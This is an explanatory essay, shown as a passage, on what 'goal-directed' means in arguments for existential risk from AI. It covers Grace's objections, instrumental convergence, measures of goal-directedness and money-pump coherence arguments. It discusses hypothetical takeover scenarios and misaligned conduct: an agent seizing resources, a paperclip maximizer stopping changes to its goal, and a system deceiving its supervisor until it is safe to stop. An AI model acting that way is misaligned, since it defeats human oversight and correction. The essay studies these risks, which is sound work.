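# What "goal-directed" means, and whether a system can act without a single goal

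## The risk argument and Grace's objection to it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other loss so severe that humanity would never recover. Since the 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could pose such a risk. Many of their arguments concern agents, which are AI systems that have goals in the outside world and act in whatever way they expect to serve those goals best. On this view, an agent with the wrong goals would compete with humanity for control of the future.

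How well the argument works depends on what "goal-directed" means. In the loosest sense, a system is goal-directed if it tends to bring about some outcome across a range of circumstances, which is true of a great many things. In decision theory's much stricter sense, a goal-directed agent always does what is best according to one fixed evaluation of everything that could happen. People can easily switch from one sense to the other in the middle of an argument.

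Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) presents a version of the argument with six premises, which run from the feasibility of building powerful agents by 2070 to the claim that humanity's loss of power to them would be an existential catastrophe. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace reconstructed a shorter version to list the holes she saw in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

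Grace reconstructs the risk argument in three steps. First, if people build superhuman AI systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. Second, the outcomes that goal-directed superhuman systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, if most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it, either quickly through overwhelming technology or slowly by accumulating resources.

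The first step of the argument rests on three claims. Goal-directed behaviour is commercially valuable because a customer can give the machine an objective and leave the strategy to it. Machine-learning training may produce goal-directed systems unintentionally. Coherence arguments, which hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose things it values, suggest that a somewhat goal-directed system will become more so. AI Impacts' *Agency* concludes that there is "probably a pressure to become more coherent".

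Several reasons support the second step. Nobody knows how to give a machine human goals, and goals that differ from them only slightly may still conflict with them violently. But it is easy to find goals that are useful at first and terrible later. For example, an AI system whose sole objective was to maximize a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had the influence to pursue revenue at society's expense. Even if developers found a good goal, they would have no known procedure for instilling it. Much of this reasoning relies on the idea that most goals give an agent a reason to control everything, and that idea applies to goal-directedness in the strict sense.

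### What a utility maximizer is

A utility function assigns one number to every outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to it:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

A utility maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs and one fixed utility function.

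The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. She assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry with an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry without one.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

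A maximizer takes the umbrella. If the numbers are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the walker still likes walking free and dry best and getting wet least, but a maximizer now leaves the umbrella at home, because taking it scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. So a ranking of outcomes alone does not determine what a maximizer will do. The function also has to specify how much better one outcome is than another.

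A true maximizer has to choose consistently in every decision problem, not just in one sequence of choices. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a formal version in which a single function over final outcomes governs every choice in every possible decision problem. Such an agent ranks its options in the same order, whatever other options are available and whatever it chose earlier. Tarsney calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". It doesn't restrict the content of the goals, so the function could rank paperclips highest, or human welfare.

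### Red things and cubes

Grace's own example shows why exact maximizers end up as rivals. One person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. Both could get their wish if all things were red cubes, but painting and cutting both take energy. If either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably at odds.

If a wholly red world has a utility of 1 and every other world has a utility of 0, extra energy that raises the chance of success from 98 to 99 per cent raises expected utility from 0.98 to 0.99. An exact maximizer takes the energy unless doing so would reduce expected utility by more than 0.01. Its utility function gives the cubes no value, so the other person's loss does not count against taking the energy.

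This is a case of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources, influence and its own survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the claim in 2012. Tarsney's list of proposed means also includes information, better cognition, keeping options open and protecting the agent's own goals from tampering. For example, a machine that maximizes paperclips has reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal to making fewer paperclips, because the change would result in fewer paperclips, which is a loss by its present goal.

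Grace describes several limits to this inference that apply even to maximizers. A utility function may be easy to satisfy, or may concern only the near future. For example, a player who cares most about winning her current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to improve her play. Taking control of everything also requires a lot of effort. Grace remarks that taking over the universe would help her find romance if it took no effort, but that it is still a laughable plan. AI systems might find the takeover easier than she would, but we can't work out how much easier from the idea of convergence alone.

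In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the related argument that power's usefulness for many goals does not imply that many agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. A utility maximizer could show the same restraint if its one function gave enough weight to other people, so the example bears on which goals an agent has. Thorstad mentions, but does not pursue, a separate doubt about whether artificial agents fit the model of expected-utility maximization at all.

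Tarsney's assessment is more favourable, but it does not resolve that doubt either. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, and argues that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. But he derives this for agents that maximize expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random to represent our ignorance of their goals. Grace's objection starts with the separate question of whether anyone will build such agents.

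### The gap between step one and step two

Grace grants that exact maximization would make a large class of goals deadly, but she doubts that the forces in step one favour it. Perhaps markets reward one kind of goal-directedness, training yields another, and only a third makes a system dangerous. Then each premise might be true in some sense of "goal-directed", but the conclusion would not follow, because the term would mean different things in different premises.

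Grace argues that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances and still fail to take an effective opportunity to promote it. She is answering the obvious reply that a system inclined toward an outcome in any sense has an interest in whatever would help bring it about. To think so is to assume that the system sticks to one evaluation of everything, which she writes is "part of utility maximization, not a law of physical systems".

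Grace calls machines that push toward particular goals without being utility maximizers pseudo-agents. They certainly exist, and on her account they are the only goal-directed machines that can, because exact maximization is computationally intractable. The number of possible plans grows too fast for any physical computer to compare them all. Ten options at each of twenty steps already give 10^20 plans, even before accounting for uncertainty about their results. Every physical thing with goals must therefore take shortcuts, and she counts humans as pseudo-agents too, "at best".

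This point alone offers little reassurance, because a system that falls slightly short of perfect maximization may be nearly as dangerous as a perfect one. Grace says humans "seem enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming". She imagines a spectrum that begins with a thermostat, followed by one that controls the windows intelligently. Near the far end is a system, still only a pseudo-agent, that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the surrounding culture and building a mining empire.

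The objection therefore depends mainly on a narrower class of systems, which Grace calls weak pseudo-agents. A weak pseudo-agent makes some outcome much more likely while resembling a maximizer even less than humans do. It might never search for new ways to bring the outcome about, or never modify itself to pursue the outcome more consistently. Grace thinks it plausible that many such systems are possible. If they can do much of the work that people want from AI, step one can be true in the sense that matters to customers while step two fails.

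Of the three forces, Grace thinks the economic one pushes both toward and away from utility maximization, since a customer who cannot state a utility function exactly has reason to avoid a machine that would pursue the misstated version to the limit. She says she does not know what kind of entity training most naturally produces. She has more difficulty with coherence arguments, because they do point to utility maximization in particular. She accepts this as "broadly right" but doubts that a system that revises itself piecemeal must become a utility maximizer.

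To show what the world might be like if the gap is real, Grace describes AI systems that trade shares, direct traffic, try to win elections for the Democrats or try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. These systems plan and forecast, but they do not invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers did not give them that pattern of behaviour. The Walmart system behaves like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, who has a fairly narrow idea of what the job involves.

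A later statement of the argument narrows step one, which makes the gap easier to see. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 wiki page whose primary author is Grace, claims only that at least some superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. It defines a goal-directed system as one that systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world likelier than others, and it explicitly includes humans, despite their inconsistencies. Defined this way, step one is much easier to accept, but it also supports less, so step two now has to establish that ordinary, inconsistent goal-pursuit leads to a drive for control. The page repeats the objection using the example of horses, which are weakly agentic, far from zealous, and plausibly worth more to their owners than a horse that zealously optimized for something.

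### Forces of unknown strength, a bar of unknown height

Even if all three forces push toward the dangerous kind of goal-directedness, the argument has a second gap. The forces are presumably finite, and the argument gives no measure of their strength. Coherence arguments may describe a real pressure on a given system, but they don't establish whether that pressure would change it within a week of operation or over centuries. The amount of goal-directedness that is enough for disaster is also unknown. If a utility maximizer would bring disaster and a rock would not, the threshold lies somewhere between them.

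Grace regards both as empirical questions, and until someone investigates them, pointing to a force of unknown strength does not show that disaster will come within any particular time. The wiki page makes the same objection to the argument as a whole, calling its success "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". The lack of evidence does not rule out disaster either, since the force may be strong and the bar may be low.

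To show how this second gap could matter, Grace imagined an economy that mostly demanded systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output "without reference to the world", with only a few systems as agentic as humans. In June 2025, Tarsney described language agents, in which a language model takes an objective from a user, plans for it, and has the plan carried out automatically with updates from the environment. He expected developers to build increasingly agentic systems because such systems can substitute for human labour. Both points weaken Grace's guess about demand, but they don't establish how close these systems come to the degree of goal-directedness the risk argument requires.

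Grace presents the gaps as places where she does not know how to complete the argument, not as a refutation of the case for AI risk. She says that a gap is "not necessarily unfillable", that somebody may have filled it in writings she had not read, and that she might even think a particular gap can probably be filled. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how one would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. The 2024 page takes a similar position, calling the argument "suggestive but not watertight" and the probability of its conclusion non-negligible.

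### Three ways of not being a maximizer

The phrase "not a utility maximizer" covers systems that have little in common. At least three kinds need separating, because they differ in how much of the original danger remains.

Some systems approximate one utility function. They evaluate outcomes by a single standard and fall short of it only because they cannot examine every plan or foresee every result. The person who wants all things red might compare a thousand plans rather than every possible plan, but she still has a use for the other person's energy. More computing power would bring her closer to exact maximization, so this kind of shortfall is the least reassuring.

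Other systems have several conflicting criteria and no single function that combines them. Grace gives a simple example, a cycle in which an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. No assignment of numbers fits these preferences, because the number for apples would have to be higher than itself. Conflict can also leave a ranking incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there may be no answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's, but a utility function has to supply one. A companion entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists such incommensurable goods among four major challenges to the view that the theory describes all rational preferences. More computing power does not by itself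 resolve these conflicts, because there is no single standard for the calculations to approach. Whether such a system grabs resources may depend on which criterion prevails at the time.

Grace also imagines a machine that has only reflexes. It consists of a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules, each linking a situation to a movement, which together produce some outcome fairly reliably in a familiar setting. The machine doesn't compare outcomes or search for ways to reach one, so nobody should expect it to produce the same outcome in a novel setting.

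These three can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) quotes a technical definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a decision is goal-directed, with respect to a given utility function, to the extent that it is well predicted by the hypothesis that the system is optimizing that function. The standard example is a mouse that turns left or right in a maze and may or may not have the goal of eating cheese. The definition usefully allows for degrees. But a well-made reflex machine, observed only in the setting its designer tuned it for, could score about as well as a system that searches for plans, and an observer would have to change the maze to see the difference.

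### Five questions

A single scale from "less agentic" to "more agentic" hides such differences. Grace suspects that her own spectrum does this, since a tendency to become more coherent may be a fairly different axis from consistency in evaluating options, and calling both "more agentic" obscures the difference. For a related reason, Dung proposes a profile in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that rates a system separately on goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on its surroundings, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Grace's text also yields five questions, and their answers may differ for the same system.

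1. Does the system hold an outcome across changed circumstances? This is goal-directedness in the loosest sense. The answer always needs a range attached, because a machine that copes with every room in one house may fail in the house next door.

2. Does it find new routes to the outcome? A thermostat that switches the heating on and off has one route. A system that worked out for itself that insulation would also keep the room warm would have found another.

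3. Does it evaluate options consistently? The cycle of apples, bananas, oranges and pears fails here, and so does an agent whose verdict on two options changes with the way somebody describes them.

4. Does it reform itself to be more consistent? An agent may have conflicting preferences for its whole existence and do nothing about them. For an exact maximizer the question does not arise, since there would be nothing to reform.

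5. Does it take any effective opportunity to promote the outcome? A system might be able to work out a new route and still not use it, because the route lies outside the pattern of behaviour it has learned. Step two of the risk argument leans hardest on this question. The person who wants all things red threatens the person who wants cubes only if she reaches for the energy whenever reaching for it would help.

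## A thermostat: when is it right to say that a system has a goal?

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting, then turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Someone who thinks of it as trying to keep the room at 68 degrees will predict its behavior fairly well. Yet few people would call it an agent, let alone a dangerous one. Grace describes a spectrum from simple machines to near-maximizers, with the thermostat at the bottom and each upgrade adding something different.

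The first upgrade is a better algorithm for adjusting the heat. It might learn that the radiators keep warming the room for twenty minutes after the boiler stops, and switch the boiler off early. This makes the thermostat more accurate and less wasteful, but it still controls only one switch. Adding intelligent control of the windows gives it another way to reach the same temperature. On a mild afternoon, it can cool the room by opening a window or by waiting, so it now has to compare options, although its designer listed them all in advance.

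The machine with the mining empire is at the far end. Grace says it "deftly seeks out and seizes well-priced opportunities" to keep the room at 68 degrees. No designer listed these opportunities, so the machine needs a model of the world far beyond the room to find them. To use them, it has to spend resources now for warmth years later, and treat other people as a means of keeping the room at that temperature. The step to this machine is far bigger than the earlier steps, and it introduces nearly all of the danger.

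The thermostat also supports Grace's doubt that this spectrum has only one dimension. It is more consistent than its owner, because its response to 66 degrees doesn't depend on mood or on how somebody describes the temperature. But it never finds a new way to warm the room, whereas its owner can think of insulating the loft, even if she contradicts herself daily about how warm she likes the room. Nobody can say which of them is more goal-directed without first deciding whether consistency or resourcefulness matters more.

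### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed a definition of purpose that covers both thermostats and animals. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to reduce the difference between the current state of affairs and some other state. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics.

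For Rosenblueth and colleagues, purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal hold back outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. A thermostat has this feedback because it measures the room's temperature and shuts the heating off when the room is warm enough. A heater on a timer may keep the room just as comfortable through a normal week, but it has no such feedback, so if someone leaves a window open it will keep to its schedule however cold the room gets.

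Philosophers of biology later tried to say what such feedback achieves. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews that debate, including Ernest Nagel's 1977 account, which gave plasticity and persistence as the two main marks of a goal-directed system. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different pathways and from different starting points. It is persistent if it keeps heading for the goal when something disturbs it, because internal adjustments compensate for the disturbance. Nagel's example was the human body, which holds the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. A thermostat is persistent, since it runs the heating for longer on a colder night. It is only partly plastic, because it can start from many temperatures but has a single pathway to the right one. If it also controlled the windows, it would have more than one pathway and would be fully plastic.

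A marble in a bowl is a problem for this account. It settles at the bottom wherever somebody releases it and returns there after a nudge, but Nagel did not want to say it has a goal. He added a condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure, to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. Two other cases are more serious problems. A salmon may swim toward the stream where it hatched even after the stream has dried up and can no longer send corrective signals. Humans drop projects halfway and change their minds, so many of their actions are not persistent, although nearly everyone in the debate counted deliberate human action as goal-directed.

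Okasha thinks the problem is that a system's actual behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined. For him, the best hope for an objective definition is a state inside the system, not necessarily a conscious one, that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. The thermostat does surprisingly well by this test, since its setting represents the target temperature and it works by comparing the room with that setting. Some animals do worse. Experiments found no planning in the hunting spider *Portia*, although it appears to survey the ground before taking long detours around obstacles, during which it loses sight of its prey. The spider chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view.

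### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question by asking how an observer predicts what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts its behavior from its material make-up and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and works out what it would do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. An observer can take either stance toward any system. On Dennett's view, the only sensible question is whether the intentional stance helps with prediction, and there is no sharp line between real goals and "as if" goals.

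*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three of Dennett's examples to show where the intentional stance helps. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground is useless, because the desire would not explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A mechanical description of a program that plays the board game Go would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and informative to an opponent. Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Its mechanical description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as its goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither description has much of an advantage.

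The part of the Go program that Orseau and colleagues have in mind is a network that proposes a move directly from the board position, and it plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. So the intentional stance can work very well for a purely reactive system. The stance's success is therefore weak evidence that a system looks for new ways to reach its goal, the ability that separates the mining-empire machine from the rest of Grace's spectrum.

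### Fact, bias or heuristic

Okasha asks whether statements about goals are literally true, a human bias, or a useful fiction, and gives a different answer for each of three uses of the word "goal" in biology.

He is sceptical about the broad use of the term, which covers everything from embryonic development to migration to the working of an engine. The mechanisms behind these processes have little in common. Someone who learns how a salamander regrows a limb learns nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. Psychology experiments also suggest that people tend, from an early age, to see purpose where there is none. Perhaps these processes are alike only in that people who watch them see a purpose.

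In a narrower sense, behaviour is "goal-directed" only if it comes from a mental representation of a goal. Okasha thinks some non-human animals probably behave this way. Scrub jays, for example, delay hiding food while other birds are watching, and the researchers who studied them argue that explanations without beliefs and desires fail. *Portia* shows that attributing a mental representation of a goal can also be a mistake, one that hides the mechanism behind the behaviour.

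Evolutionary biologists use the word in another way when they describe an organism as an agent trying to reproduce. This is usually a metaphor, but Okasha defends it as a valuable one because most organisms have what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that their traits evolved to serve a single overall end. He also shows how this unity can fail. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The parasite needs this to complete its life cycle, but the ant's foraging still serves the ant, so a biologist who looked for one goal behind all of the ant's behaviour would misunderstand it.

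By this standard, a whole system has a goal only if its parts mostly work toward the same outcome. A thermostat meets this condition trivially because it has so few parts that could work toward different outcomes. For anything more complicated, an investigator has to check whether the parts work together.

### What alignment researchers expect of the word

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have drawn on these older accounts and added requirements. Five properties recur in their writing. Goals have to come from a restricted set, because otherwise any behaviour fits some utility function. Describing the system by its goal should predict its behaviour better than a mechanical description does. The system should also adapt when its surroundings change, take distant consequences into account, and pursue its goal efficiently, although it needs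 only minimal success, since a poor chess player has the goal of winning just as much as a good one does.

A thermostat adapts within its range and is reasonably efficient, but it takes no account of distant consequences. Of the five properties, only this one is peculiar to alignment research. Neuroscientists and followers of Dennett accept goals that concern only the next ten seconds. Alignment researchers include foresight because the behaviour they fear, such as gathering resources or deceiving a supervisor until it is safe to stop, benefits a system only later. Their list thus mixes what makes something a goal with what makes a goal dangerous, and a definition that satisfied all five intuitions might still not make the risk argument valid.

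### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two families of explanation. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" chooses the outputs that best serve some utility function, apart from occasional errors. The observer works out how probable the recorded outputs were under each family, averaging over its members:

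M(device) = Σ weight of d × P(outputs, given inputs and device d)

M(agent) = Σ weight of u × P(outputs, given inputs and an agent with utility function u)

The weights are prior probabilities. In the most general version of the scheme, a device's weight halves with every extra bit that its description requires, so complicated rules start at a disadvantage. If the observer gives the two families even odds beforehand, Bayes' rule yields

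P(agent, given the behaviour) = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)]

The method was tested on a triangle moving around a small grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the square in front of it, which still allows about 10^14 different rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were over 900 to one that it was an agent. When it meandered to the blue balloon, taking 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, the odds were still nearly 100,000 to one in favour of an agent, because a simple reflex was so unlikely to get there at all. The method can therefore recognize a goal in a system that is fairly bad at pursuing it.

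On its most instructive trip, the triangle headed toward the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. The device explanation fit these movements far better when agents were limited to a single goal for the whole trip. When Orseau and colleagues allowed an agent to switch goals from time to time, the agent explanation fit the same movements overwhelmingly better. An observer who assumes that an agent must have one goal throughout can therefore conclude that a system with two goals has none.

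For a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device. This figure is less informative than it seems, because the method assumes that one of its two explanations must be right. Both predicted the random walk badly, though the device explanation did slightly better.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, but they measure how much a goal helps to predict a system's choices instead of comparing the goal with a rival explanation. The score is zero if assuming that the system optimizes a given utility function predicts its choices no better than random guessing.

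The supposition has to yield definite predictions, and it should not count only perfect performers as having goals. For each level of expected utility that a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random way of behaving that reaches it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name of the measure.) This builds in nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of competence. For a single decision, the resulting predictions have the form

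P(action a, in situation s) = exp(β × EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′, s))

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the predictions concentrate on the best action. The score is the average log probability that the best-fitting β gives to what the system really does, minus the log probability of a uniform guess:

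MEG = max over β of average [log P(action taken) − log(1 / number of actions)]

MacDermott and colleagues work this out for the mouse in the maze, and a very simple thermostat has the same structure. Suppose the room is cold half the time and warm half the time, and the thermostat makes one decision, heating on or heating off. Heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone makes the room comfortable, with a utility of +1. The opposite choices make it uncomfortable, with a utility of −1. If the thermostat is a little faulty and makes the right choice 80 per cent of the time, whichever state the room is in, its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

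The formula puts the probability of the right choice at e^β / (e^β + e^−β), and this equals 0.8 when β is the natural logarithm of 2. With that β, the average log probability of the thermostat's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin-flip prediction would score ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is 0.19, which is the thermostat's goal-directedness toward a comfortable room. The same steps give scores for other thermostats:

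| Thermostat | Right choices | Expected utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 100% | 1 | 0.69 |
| Slightly faulty | 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Heating stuck on | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Wired backwards | 0% | −1 | 0.69 |

The random thermostat makes the room comfortable half the time, but it scores zero because supposing that it aims at comfort doesn't help an observer predict what it does. The thermostat with its heating stuck on also scores zero. Its behavior is perfectly predictable, but supposing that it aims at comfort doesn't help predict it either.

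Surprisingly, the thermostat in the bottom row, which is wired backwards so that it heats warm rooms and leaves cold ones unheated, scores as high as a flawless one. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score reflects how unlikely the system's record is to be an accident, and being wrong every time is as unlikely as being right every time. Anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

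The score provably has several useful properties. Doubling all the utilities leaves it unchanged, as it should, because the units of utility are arbitrary. A system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. The maximum for each decision is the natural logarithm of the number of options, and the maxima add up over a series of decisions, so the score shouldn't be read as a measure of danger. A flawless thermostat that makes 24 hourly on-or-off decisions, each with one right answer, can score 24 × 0.69, or about 16.6, while a machine that makes one brilliant choice among a thousand investments can score at most 6.9.

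In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues measured the goal-directedness of agents on a grid with a cliff, wind and a goal square. As they made the agents choose at random more often, the scores fell toward zero, even when the algorithm could search a whole class of utility functions for one that fitted. In another experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. An optimal agent's score for the stated goal fell, because succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying to succeed. The score stayed high when the algorithm could choose the utility function itself, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a goal narrower than the stated one predicted this behavior better.

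### How much depends on the observer

That last result is close to the objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. A score describes how well somebody's model fits a system, and that person chose the model's variables and candidate goals. Several of the supporting arguments use altered versions of the mouse and its cheese, and they differ a good deal in strength.

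The weakest objection concerns goals that are out of reach. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get it as any other, and the paper concludes that the definition would make any agent goal-directed toward anything beyond its influence. But the actual measure gives zero in such cases, as the paper notes in a footnote. A thermostat with a cut wire to the boiler scores zero for warmth however it switches. As MacDermott and colleagues themselves point out, this means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, not that the goal is missing.

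A better argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, a thermostat's goal might be a certain room temperature, a certain reading on its own sensor, or the comfort of the people in the room, and in normal use all three change together. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the problem worse. If a system can influence a final outcome only through an intermediate one, it will appear at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate outcome as toward the final one. Since the thermostat affects comfort only through temperature, no record of its switching could show that comfort describes its goal better than temperature does.

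The choice of variables can also produce absurd results. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score if it is measured against its own actions with a rich enough set of utility functions. The thermostat with its heating stuck on would then count as perfectly directed toward having its heating on. MacDermott and colleagues admit this and recommend measuring systems against outcomes in the world instead, though someone still has to choose those outcomes.

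Yet an experimenter can settle many of these ambiguities. Holding a warm lamp next to the sensor will show that the thermostat responds to the temperature at the sensor, not the temperature of the room as a whole. Okasha describes a similar case from biology. Freshwater plankton change their depth during the day, and artificial lights can show that they are tracking light intensity, even though the benefit to them is probably something that varies with the light, such as avoiding predators. The observer chooses which variables to compare, but the plankton's response to the lamp doesn't depend on her choice. The dependence on the observer is real but weaker than the paper's title suggests.

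The paper also adds a second mouse. When each animal's best move depends on what the other will do, the simple causal model no longer applies, and the calculations that replace it grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit for AI systems that deal with people and one another. The limit matters less when the observer already knows how the other party behaves. She could treat an air conditioner in the same room as part of the thermostat's surroundings if it doesn't change its behaviour in response to the thermostat.

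The paper also doubts that looking inside the system avoids these problems. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that goals have no unique internal signature, but grant that the classifiers they tried may be at fault. The networks only sorted points into groups and took no actions, so the result is weak evidence about whether a planning system represents its goal.

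The paper's position is milder than its headline claim. It accepts goal-directedness measures as tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. A different limitation matters more for the risk argument. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the circumstances in which somebody has observed the system. After an uneventful week, a plain thermostat and one that would go into mining if it had the money could receive the same score. To tell them apart, an observer would have to give them something like a bank account and watch how they used it. Doing that with a dangerous machine would be reckless, so *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* recommends realistic simulations. It concedes that people may come to use AI systems in ways that today's simulations do not include.

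## A twitching robot and a bot that overpays for a gym: does rationality push systems toward one goal?

A system with many preferences, unlike a thermostat with a single setting, can contradict itself, and coherence arguments hold that it will lose things it values as a result. That would give the system a reason to remove its contradictions, and a system that had removed them all would be a utility maximizer. Grace's objection assumes that useful systems can stay well short of maximization, so a strong pressure to remove contradictions would undermine the objection, even if nobody set out to build a maximizer.

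### The money pump

The usual coherence argument involves a money pump, which is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and prefers any fruit to none. Suppose the agent has an apple and a dollar, and will pay one cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers.

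| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | apple | $1.00 |
| 1 | apple | quince | $0.99 |
| 2 | quince | pear | $0.98 |
| 3 | pear | apple | $0.97 |

After three trades the agent has an apple again and three cents less. A trader can repeat the circuit 33 times, until the agent has one cent left. The agent could have spent that money on fruit, so it has given up fruit for nothing, even though it agreed to every trade.

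An agent that foresees the whole cycle of trades can refuse the first one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump, but argues that other versions work even against agents that use it. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses a version with no trader, in which someone with cyclic preferences has to choose once from all three options. Whatever he picks, he would prefer another. This is a good reason to call his preferences irrational, but a weaker reason to expect them to change, because nobody is taking his money.

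### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The step from avoiding such losses to maximizing utility usually relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent's preferences fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

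- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the lottery is identical.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

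The fruit lover violates Transitivity, so no utility function fits its preferences. But the theorem isn't about trades or losses, so it doesn't show that an agent is worse off for violating an axiom. It also doesn't predict that intelligent systems will satisfy the axioms. Finally, it leaves open what the outcomes are and how the agent ranks them, and this freedom is the basis of the best-known objection to using the theorem to argue for AI risk.

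### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every possible system looks like a utility maximizer, so looking like one does not set a system apart. He was objecting to an argument about AI systems far more intelligent than any human. According to that argument, such a system would already have fixed any contradiction in its choices that humans could spot, so it should look to us like a utility maximizer, and utility maximizers are dangerous.

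A robot that twitches on the floor makes the point. Let h stand for everything that has happened so far and a for the robot's next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

If the robot's next three movements are a kick, a jerk and another kick, it scores 3 on U, and any other three movements would score less. The twitching robot therefore maximizes U, and we can construct a similar function for any other behaviour.

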